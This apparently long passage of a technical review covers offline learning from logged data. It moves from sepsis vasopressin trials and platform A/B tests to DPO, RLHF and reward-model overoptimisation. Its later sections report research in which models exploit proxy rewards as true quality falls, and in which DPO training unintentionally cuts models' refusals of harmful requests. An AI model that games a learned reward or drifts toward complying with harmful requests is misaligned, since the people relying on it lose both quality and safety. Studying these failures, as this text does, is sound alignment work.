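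Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, consider the apparent benefit in OVISS larger than trials would suggest. They cite pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, which found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). The gap is smaller than it looks because an odds ratio exaggerates the change in risk when deaths are common. If 33% of patients would otherwise die, an odds ratio of 0.81 lowers mortality to 28.5%, a relative risk of 0.86. If 50% would otherwise die, the relative risk is about 0.90. These figures are near the lower end of the trials' interval, and those trials mostly tested whether to use the drug, not when to start it.

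The risk of confounding is a more serious objection. The *E-value* measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain away an association. If $R$ is the relative risk, inverted so that it is above 1, then

$$E=R+\sqrt{R(R-1)}$$

With a relative risk of 0.90, $R$ is 1.11 and the E-value is 1.46, the figure Murray and colleagues report for OVISS. A factor that was 1.46 times as common among patients treated according to the rule, and that raised the chance of survival by a similar ratio, could account for the whole effect. OVISS did not capture antibiotic treatment or whether doctors had controlled the source of the infection, as Murray and colleagues point out, and either could plausibly be that strong.

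They also criticise the reward. A death subtracted 20 points and each reduction in norepinephrine added 1, so before discounting, 20 reductions would cancel a death. A policy could therefore score well by reducing norepinephrine without saving lives. In addition, OVISS compared its rule only with simple rules that start vasopressin late, for instance when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 μg per kilogram per minute. Murray and colleagues suggest 0.25 as a fairer threshold. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the learned rule is better than a simple instruction to start earlier.

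A randomised trial can remove the confounding. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes VASSPR, a trial in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. In some months, a hospital's policy is to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 μg of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. In the other months, the threshold is 0.4 μg. (The protocol's abstract misprints the unit as milligrams.)

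The researchers chose each hospital's first threshold at random, and the hospital then switched thresholds every month. A patient's group therefore depends on the month, not on how ill the patient looks. Doctors can still depart from the assigned threshold, but this does not reintroduce confounding because the main analysis compares all patients by assigned group. These departures make the two groups' treatment more alike, which would shrink any difference in survival.

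VASSPR began enrolling in February 2024, before OVISS came out, and does not test the OVISS rule. That rule uses 14 variables, while VASSPR uses a single dose threshold. If the low threshold saves more lives, this would support the general idea of starting earlier, but it would also support adopting the low threshold by itself, without a learned policy. To test whether the learned rule adds anything, researchers would have to randomise patients between that rule and a simple low threshold.

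A negative result would also be hard to interpret. With the planned 2,050 patients, VASSPR has an 80% chance of detecting a drop in 28-day mortality from 33% to 27.6%. If the true effect matched the OVISS odds ratio, mortality would fall only to 28.5%, and the chance of detecting that drop would be about 65%. With the relative risk of 0.95 from the pooled trials, the chance would be about 14%. The chance of detecting an effect is limited partly because about 600 of the patients were not expected to reach even the lower threshold, so the choice of threshold could not affect them.

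An older randomised trial, the Vasopressin and Septic Shock Trial, provides some support for early use. Peltan and colleagues note that adding vasopressin helped only patients who were receiving less than 15 μg of norepinephrine per minute. Because this is a subgroup result, it is more a reason to run VASSPR than a substitute for it. FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes another planned trial, a Cleveland Clinic pilot that will use electronic records to randomise about 300 individual patients to early or standard timing.

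VASSPR was possible partly because doctors already used both thresholds, which was one of the ethics board's grounds for waiving individual consent. That argument would not apply to a policy that recommended doses no doctor gives, so the recommendations with the least support in the records are the hardest to test on patients.

### Live tests on platforms

Platforms can test policies much more easily with an *A/B test*, in which a company randomly assigns users to the old system or a new one and compares what they do. A mistake usually loses the company some revenue or viewing time. Millions of users may take part, and they are needed because the differences are often tiny. A company would need about 31 million displays in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% relative improvement in a click rate of 0.5%.

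In 2019, Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google reported several A/B tests on YouTube. Their recommender chose from millions of videos and learned from logs of what earlier systems had shown. When they added importance weights to correct for those systems' choices, users watched 0.53% more videos, though total viewing time did not change significantly. A further correction, to account for YouTube showing several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16%.

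The result most relevant to this failure came from YouTube, whose system capped importance weights. When researchers removed the cap, viewing time among real users fell by 0.52%. The researchers attributed the drop to overfitting, which was also the weakness in the experiments on logged clicks.

However, YouTube's system kept training on data less than a day old, so it was not purely offline, and users' responses could soon correct its mistakes. These tests therefore show that correcting for past choices helps, but they provide little evidence about how a policy would perform if it learned once from a fixed log and then ran for months.

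In 2018, Gilotte and colleagues tested off-policy evaluation at the advertising company Criteo by comparing offline estimates with the results of past A/B tests. They found that two standard estimators, importance weighting with capped weights and its self-normalised form, did not balance bias and variance well enough. Capping the weights makes estimates more stable but also biases them. In the earlier shop example, each logged display of a jacket had a weight of 40, so a cap of 10 would give the new policy credit for only a quarter of the jacket's clicks. Gilotte and colleagues proposed estimators that correct for this loss, and these agreed better with the A/B test results.

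This is stronger evidence than a simulation, since the outcomes came from real users. But companies only A/B test policies they already consider promising, and these often resemble the current system. An estimator that works on such policies may still fail on a policy that mostly chooses unsupported items.

Jeunen and colleagues (2024) used pessimism at the social media company ShareChat to decide how much weight a live recommender should give to signals such as clicks, shares and viewing time. They chose the policy with the highest lower bound on a long-term measure of success. The usual formula made the confidence bounds too narrow, so they widened them by an amount that depends on the policy. They report that live experiments supported the method. A comparison with the old system, however, combines the effect of pessimism with every other change. To measure the effect of pessimism alone,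 a company would need to run two new policies side by side, one chosen by its lower bound and the other by its plain estimate.

### Missing failures

Published tests probably give too favourable a picture, because companies have little reason to describe a launch that failed. Suppose companies test 200 new policies, none of which makes any difference. In two-sided tests at the usual 5% significance level, about five will appear significantly better by chance. If companies publish only those five results, readers will see five successes and no failures. YouTube's report of a 0.52% loss is useful partly because such reports are uncommon, and even it appeared in a paper about a successful system.

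Selective publication also exaggerates the size of real effects. At VASSPR's expected mortality, a treatment with a relative risk of 0.95 would lower mortality by 1.65 percentage points. In a trial of VASSPR's size, the estimated benefit has to reach about 3.8 points to be statistically significant. If journals published only significant benefits, every published estimate from such trials would be more than twice the true effect. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, because journals would be selecting trials for their high estimates, as an analyst does when choosing among treatments.

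Medicine partly addresses the problem of unpublished failures by registering trials in advance. The VASSPR researchers registered their trial before enrolling anyone, named 28-day mortality as the main outcome and committed to publishing the results, so other researchers would notice if the results never appeared. Companies do not normally register their A/B tests, so outsiders cannot count the failures. Outsiders also cannot learn how often offline checks wrongly reject good policies, because companies rarely run live tests of policies that fail those checks.

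## Theory: preference training of language models as an offline problem

When a language model learns from stored human preferences, the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. The stored preferences cover only a tiny share of the responses the model could give, so training may push it towards responses that nobody has judged.

### From preference pairs to a reward model

Preference training starts from a *reference model*, usually one already trained to imitate good example answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which the reference model writes two responses to a prompt and a person picks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the person's choice make up a *preference pair*.

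A hospital record shows the result of one treatment per patient, while a preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt. The comparison is only relative, so the label marks one response as preferred even if both are bad.

Analysts turn these choices into numbers with the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

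$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher is preferred with probability 73%, and one whose reward is three points higher with probability 95%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, so the data can only determine differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt.

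Real preferences don't always fit this model. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) cites evidence that they are often inconsistent, change over time and can be cyclic. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices.

A *reward model* is a network that gives each response a score. Developers train it to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

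where the average runs over the stored pairs, $y^+$ is the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one.

### From the reward model to DPO

Developers then train the language model to score well without drifting too far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is the KL-penalised objective from the earlier discussion of pessimism, with the reference model in place of the doctors' policy. (Papers on language models usually write β for λ.) In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO adjusts the language model to raise this objective.

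For each prompt, the best policy has the same form as before, with the normalising sum $Z(x)$ now written out:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

This policy is best because the objective for that prompt equals $\lambda\ln Z(x)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it has its maximum, zero, when $\pi=\pi_r$.

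Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum includes every possible response. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) avoids the problem. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\ln\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the model in training in place of $\pi_r$, which turns the reward model's loss into a loss for the language model itself:

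$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\sigma\left(\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The quantity $\lambda\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the model's *implicit reward* for a response. DPO needs only the stored pairs and the probabilities that the two models assign to the responses in them, so it trains without a separate reward model or new responses.

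### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the data contain one pair, in which a rater preferred A to B. Two trained policies could look like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Policy favouring A | 0.70 | 0.007 | 0.293 |
| Policy favouring C | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.9495 |

Both trained policies make A exactly 100 times as likely as B. The DPO loss depends only on that ratio and its value under the reference model, so both policies have the same loss. With λ = 0.1, the default Rafailov and colleagues use for most tasks, the loss is 0.49, down from 0.69 at the start of training. Yet one policy usually gives the response the rater preferred, while the other nearly always gives one that no rater saw.

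*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) contains an earlier example of this kind, in which a policy that minimises the DPO loss gives the unseen response 90% of the time. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) explains the underlying problem. Training can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by making the rejected response rarer, even if the preferred response also becomes rarer. The probability lost by both must then go to responses without labels.

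The example shows that the loss allows the policy favouring C, but training won't necessarily produce it. If each response had its own adjustable parameter, ordinary gradient descent from the reference model would raise A's parameter, lower B's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. When A became 100 times as likely as B, the probabilities of A, B and C would be about 94%, 1% and 5%.

A real network shares its parameters across responses. Suppose B has 100 words, A has 200 and C has 280, and training can only change how strongly the model favours longer responses. By the time A is 100 times as likely as B, C has a probability of 95% and A has fallen from 40% to 5%, even though A was preferred in the only comparison. The DPO loss is the same whether C is a more thorough answer, in which case the network has generalised well, or padding that nobody wanted.

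Xu and colleagues saw a harmful version of this in a simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one incorrect, unlabelled response from 0.11 to 0.23.

### Two routes for extrapolation

DPO on stored pairs never samples from the model during training. Updates meant for responses A and B also make response C more likely, even though C is never scored.

Reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model does sample C, but it scores C with a model fitted to the old pair. If that reward model has also learned to favour length, it might score A 0.46 points higher than B, and C 0.37 points higher than A. With λ = 0.1, the best policy for those scores again gives C 95% of the time. Here the error is in the score, and more sampling only makes the language model better at exploiting it.

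DPO and reinforcement learning from a learned reward model can reach the same bad policy. Xu and colleagues prove that any policy reinforcement learning can produce from a best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss. The reverse does not hold in their example, where the reference model gives the unseen response zero probability, because the KL penalty forbids that response and the DPO loss does not. When the reference is a language model that gives every response some probability, any policy that minimises the DPO loss is also one that reinforcement learning would produce from some best-fitting reward model.

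Fresh samples are still useful because developers can read C, check its score or cap the scores, and measure how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The KL divergence from that model is 0.48 for the policy favouring A and 1.37 for the policy favouring C, so a penalty calculated on fresh samples would be smaller for the first. DPO comes from an objective that includes this penalty, but its loss on stored pairs does not distinguish between the two policies.

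Researchers often call RLHF "online" because the model keeps producing new responses. For example, in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) vary how often the model being trained supplies new responses for DPO, and use a fixed reward model to rank them on open-ended tasks. The responses are then on-policy data, but the scores still depend on human judgements collected earlier. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) accordingly criticise both RLHF and DPO for maximising a fitted reward as if it were the true one.

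### What each method needs from the data

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study how well the data must cover the possible responses for each method to work. They assume that the reference model generated the stored responses. *Global coverage*, the all-policy coverage described earlier, requires a single constant, $C_{\text{global}}$, to limit the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for every policy and every response. Since a policy may put all its probability on the rarest response, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{global}}$. *Local coverage* requires a similar limit, $C_{\text{local}}$, only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model.

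Let ε be the average squared error of the fitted rewards on responses from the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that the loss compared with the best policy, measured by the KL-penalised objective, is at most proportional to

$$C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO,}\qquad C_{\text{local}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for RLHF}$$

The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller. An analysis of RLHF can use the local constant because the trained policy's KL divergence cannot exceed $2R/\lambda$ if every score lies between $-R$ and $R$.

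DPO has no such limit. In their counterexample, the reference model covers only two of three responses. A policy can lower its implicit reward for both covered responses by the same small amount and move the freed probability to the third. This barely affects the fit, but it makes the policy's KL divergence from the reference model infinite, so the policy's value under the objective is minus infinity.

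The RLHF guarantee depends heavily on the limit on scores. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same example if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited score. They consider this unrealistic because developers commonly clip or normalise scores. That is a fair reason to treat the methods differently, but RLHF's advantage then comes partly from clipping, which limits scores without ensuring that they are correct.

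In the example with A, B and C, the global constant is only 5, because the least likely response has a probability of 0.2, yet the data contain nothing about C. The theorem still holds because ε includes the error on C, which a single pair cannot make reliably small. More data would solve the problem, since ten pairs drawn from the reference model would leave C out only about 1% of the time.

A real language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the global constant is at least that large. The constant for RLHF is also enormous. With scores between −1 and 1 and λ = 0.1, the best policy could in principle make a response $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as likely as the reference model does. These bounds explain why DPO needs more from the data than RLHF does, but they are far too loose to predict how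 either method will perform.

New labels add information that new samples alone do not. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes offline preference learning as limited by the information in its original dataset, with an error that shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of pairs. If each new batch comes from the current model and gets fresh labels, coverage improves during training. In the three-response example, 100 new pairs from the policy favouring C would include about ten that compare C with A or B. If raters disliked C, the labels on those ten pairs would start to correct the policy.

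### Why a KL penalty may be too weak

*Overoptimisation* means the learned score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) examines whether this happens because the data lack the necessary information or because the methods use the data badly. It argues that the usual KL penalty is part of the cause.

A reward model that is accurate on the reference model's responses can be much less accurate on another policy's responses. The possible increase in error depends on the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, but the KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. If a policy makes a response 1,000 times as likely as the reference model does, the ratio is 1,000 but its logarithm is about 6.9.

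Their main example has one prompt and four responses. Here it is for 1,000 preference pairs:

| Response | Probability under the reference model | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Rare and bad | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Filler | 0.499 | 0 |

The learner knows that one of the two rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, but must learn which from the data. In about 14% of datasets, neither rare response appears, so the data fit both possibilities equally well. If the learner then guesses wrong, the KL-penalised policy with λ = 0.05 gives the bad response 96% of the time and the safe one 4%, for an average reward of 0.02.

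No method could find the good rare response from such data. But the safe response makes up half the data, and a learner that chose it would earn 0.5, so Huang and colleagues regard the result as a failure of the method. Under the single-policy guarantee described earlier, a pessimistic learner should do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover.

A stronger penalty helps in this small example, up to a point. With λ = 0.15, the policy gives the safe response 94% of the time and earns 0.47. With λ = 0.5, it stays so close to the reference model that more than a quarter of its responses are filler. Huang and colleagues construct a more complex problem in which every value of λ causes a large loss, through either overoptimisation or excessive caution. Their remedy adds a chi-squared penalty, which in the small example would limit the increase in any response's probability to roughly 21-fold.

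These are worst-case results, and later theory is more favorable to the KL penalty. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) counts the penalty as part of the goal, whereas Huang and colleagues judge a policy by its true reward alone. The paper reports that coverage of the best policy for the penalized goal is necessary and sufficient for learning. The right standard depends on whether developers value staying close to the reference model for its own sake, for instance to preserve its other abilities, or only as protection against errors in the reward. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) also cites work in which a learner that simply trusted its current estimates did about as well as one with explicit confidence bounds. That learner could collect new preferences as it went, so the result is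 only weak evidence that the same approach would work on a fixed dataset.

### How far the comparison with medicine goes

Several of the hospital's difficulties are absent or much smaller when a language model learns from stored preferences.

When a language model adds a token to its response, the next state is the old text plus that token, whereas doctors do not know how a patient's condition will change after a dose. Song and colleagues therefore treat a complete response as a single action, which removes the need for bootstrapping, or estimating long-run values one step at a time. However, Ostrovski and colleagues' experiments on Atari games suggest that extrapolation can cause the failure even without bootstrapping.

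The simplification doesn't extend to conversations. Levine points out in *Offline RL and Large Language Models* that the model doesn't control the other speaker and that much of the relevant state is private to the two speakers. A tutor that asks a question cannot know what the pupil will answer, or whether the pupil has understood. Training on single responses leaves this problem out.

Confounding is also less likely when software generates both responses from the prompt. Raters judge the same text that the model trains on, so there is no hidden factor, like a patient's unrecorded symptom, that affects both the choice of action and its result. Raters may still prefer a confident tone to a correct answer, but that is an error in the reward rather than confounding.

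A developer can easily sample new responses from a language model, and doing so harms nobody if the responses stay inside the laboratory. For example, the developer can generate 1,000 responses, notice that the model nearly always gives C, and ask people to compare C with A. A hospital, by contrast, cannot learn what an untried dose does without giving it to someone. The limit for language models is the cost of reliable labels, which Huang and colleagues say are impractical to keep collecting in many settings. Some tasks avoid even that limit. Lanchantin and colleagues train on mathematics problems with known answers, so a program can check each new response.

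In other respects the problem is harder for language models. The sepsis studies had 25 possible actions, while a short response has $10^{470}$ possible versions. Small changes in probability also multiply over a response, as they do over a hospital stay. If a new model makes each of 200 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 17,000 times as likely.

The source of the data may also be unknown. Barla and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset whose responses came from a pool of models, including GPT-4. A developer who trains a smaller model on this dataset can't calculate how likely GPT-4 was to write each response. The KL penalty also keeps the new model close to a reference model that did not produce the data. This is like keeping a treatment policy close to one hospital's practice while using another hospital's records to estimate how well treatments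 work. Rafailov and colleagues suggest reducing this mismatch by first training the reference model to imitate the preferred responses.

### What support means when every string is possible

A language model normally gives every possible string of tokens some probability, so every response formally has support under the reference model, although some sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens. This formal support is almost no evidence that a given response appears in the data. If each token in a 100-token response has a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. It may be an ordinary answer, but it will almost never appear in the data.

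DPO's implicit reward is also poorly calibrated where the reference model's probability is small, as the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) warns. Suppose training raises the probability of a response from one in a trillion to one in a billion. With λ = 0.1, its implicit reward rises by 0.69, as much as if the probability had gone from 0.05% to 50%, even though users would still almost never see the response.

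Support therefore has to refer to kinds of responses instead of exact strings. A new response is supported if the labelled pairs contain enough information about the features that make it good or bad. Song and colleagues simulated a favourable case with 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and a reward that was a weighted sum of those features. The 10,000 labelled pairs included only the first 50 responses, and the best response was not among them. Both DPO and reinforcement learning still made the best response more likely, while the preferred responses in the data became less likely on average. The labelled responses varied in every feature, so they contained enough information to estimate the reward of the unseen best response.

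Avoiding every unseen response would have prevented this improvement. But the simulation had the right features by design, and nobody can list all the features that make a real answer good. For example, a preference for longer explanations, learned from honest answers, may not hold for long answers with invented references.

A kind of response too rare to appear in the labeled data can still become common after training. Suppose the reference model produces one kind of bad answer once in 100,000 responses. A dataset of 10,000 pairs of its responses has an 82% chance of containing no example. If the reward model mistakenly scores these answers one point above all others, the optimal policy with λ = 0.1 produces them 18% of the time. With λ = 0.05, it produces almost nothing else.

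## Experiments: where offline preference training goes wrong

The theory shows that stored preferences don't rule out bad policies, but it doesn't show how often training produces one. Measuring this requires knowing the true quality of far more responses than people could rate. Many experiments therefore replace human raters with a large reward model and treat its judgements as the truth.

### A score that rises while quality falls

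In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set up the experiment that much later work copies. They used a *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of responses from a GPT-3 language model, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained *proxy* reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these pairs, and optimised for the proxy's score in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while PPO trains the model itself to raise that score.

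Under both methods, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. Two simple curves fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{PPO}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this curve using results up to $n$ = 1,000, then confirmed it with a new experiment up to $n$ = 60,000.

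The simplest form of the optimizer's curse cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance. Responses scoring 2 points above average on the proxy would then be 1 point above average on the gold score, on average, and those scoring 4 points above would be 2 points above. Optimising the proxy would raise the average gold score by less than expected, but would never lower it. The proxy's errors must therefore have been of a different kind, and were probably worse among the responses that heavy optimisation selects.

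The design rules out label noise and a badly chosen goal as causes, because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. Limited network size could still have contributed, since every proxy was smaller than the gold model. Missing information clearly mattered. Training a proxy for four passes over the same pairs gave the same gold score as training it for one, while a single pass over four times as many pairs improved the score substantially. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

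Best-of-$n$ sampling can only return responses that the reference model generated, so every response it picks has formal support. But at $n$ = 60,000, it picks a response whose proxy score the reference model reaches only about once in 60,000 samples. The proxy's training pairs would contain very few such responses.

In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. The gold score levelled off sooner but was no higher at any given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. PPO also used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same amount of optimisation, so a divergence that is safe with one method may be harmful with the other.

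Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of preference pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of $M$ comparisons then covers at most $2M$ responses and reveals nothing about the others. If the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $K$, the average gain in true reward satisfies

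$$\text{gain}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. With $p=1$ and no limit on $K$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the bound only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also implies that ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score grew about as slowly as the formula predicts. For the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. But a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula. The pattern persisted when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. However, they only selected or reweighted responses from the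 reference model, so the test doesn't cover problems that arise when training changes the model itself.

### The same curve without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO also has this problem, even though it does not train a separate reward model. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three learn from stored pairs but use different loss functions. GPT-4 judged how often the trained models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

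Win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model, and the curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO described the results well. With weak KL constraints, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models got worse almost immediately, while the largest models trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Training loss did not predict win rate.

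These experiments used real human preferences, so the results could have several causes. People often prefer longer answers, and preference training can exaggerate that tendency. Rafailov and colleagues added a penalty for length, and the rise and fall remained, so length alone does not explain it. They didn't test label noise separately, and GPT-4's biases may have affected the win rates.

They also ran a small test that isolates extrapolation. A network chose one of three actions at each step of a short sequence, and the data contained a single comparison between two sequences. All three methods gave substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while both sequences in the comparison became less likely. Conflicting preferences can't explain this, because there was only one comparison. The same failure occurs in the example with responses A, B and C.

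### DPO and PPO on the same preferences

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on a larger scale. In one experiment, they started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and used a dataset that labels safety and helpfulness separately. They preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The table shows results from the dataset's official evaluation models. Helpfulness is measured relative to a publicly released model, and higher is better.

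| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after imitating the dataset's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO, four rounds with new responses | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

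The starting model had learned from a different dataset, so the stored pairs contained responses unlike its own. Training it to imitate the dataset's safe responses before DPO reduced this mismatch and raised the safety rate by 16 points. Training on new responses labelled by a learned reward model raised the rate to nearly 100%. Both results fit the view that DPO does badly when its data don't cover what the model would write.

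But removing preference pairs, without adding new responses, also raised the safety rate to 95.8%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to noisy or controversial labels, so plain DPO's 55.4% does not measure the effect of extrapolation alone.

The gap between PPO and DPO was largest on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem and submitted ten. The starting model solved 15.2% of the problems, PPO raised this to 22.4%, and DPO lowered it to zero, with many outputs that were meaningless as code. But PPO had more information, because it trained on new programs checked against real test cases, while DPO learned from stored correct and incorrect programs. A DPO variant that also used test cases to label its own programs reached only 3.2%, so a lack of fresh data cannot fully explain DPO's failure.

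Some of PPO's advantage came from careful tuning. The starting model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems in APPS, another programming benchmark. PPO training lowered this to 18.0% before Xu and colleagues made three changes, including much larger batches, and the same model trained with those changes solved 44.4%. In ordinary dialogue, the gap between the methods was modest. GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better 42% of the time and DPO's better 30% of the time, and the rest were ties.

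### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO often makes the preferred response less likely while lowering the probability of the rejected one even more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. They trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on a single prompt to prefer the one-token answer "No" to "Never", and the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. "Yes" was among the answers whose probability rose most.

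To see why, consider how a language model chooses its next token. It represents the text so far as a vector $h$ and each possible token $z$ as a vector $W_z$. A token becomes more likely as the product $\langle W_z,h\rangle$ grows. To favour the preferred token $y^+$ over the rejected token $y^-$, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}$. A small step of size ε therefore changes every token's product by

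$$\varepsilon\,\langle W_z,\;W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\rangle$$

If $y^+$ and $y^-$ have similar meanings, the subtraction removes most of what they share. The remaining direction may be nearly unrelated to the meaning of $y^+$, or even opposite to it.

One dimension is enough to show this. Suppose each token's vector is a single number for how negative its meaning is, with 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction 1 − 2 = −1, towards less negative answers. If the model starts with 85% on "No", 10% on "Never" and 5% on "Yes", a shift of two units leaves 24% on "No", 0.4% on "Never" and 76% on "Yes". The loss has improved, because "No" is now 63 times as likely as "Never" instead of 8.5 times. (Training also adjusts the tokens' own vectors, which pushes "No" back up, so this is only one part of the effect.)

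For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the vectors $h$ at every position, giving $H^+$ for the preferred response and $H^-$ for the rejected one. Their theory predicts more displacement when

$$\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

is larger, which roughly means that the model represents the two responses similarly. They took five groups of pairs with different scores from a public preference dataset and trained on each group separately. The higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred responses lost. In the lowest-scoring groups, preferred responses became more likely. Counting how much the two texts differed did not predict displacement.

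In the most serious example, Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every request, another model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and the researchers used DPO to train the models on the resulting pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. These rates are for the training requests, and the drop on new requests was similar.

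The models already refused most of these requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. Training therefore often made one refusal less likely than another, and some of the lost probability went to compliant answers. When the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses, refusal rates rose instead.

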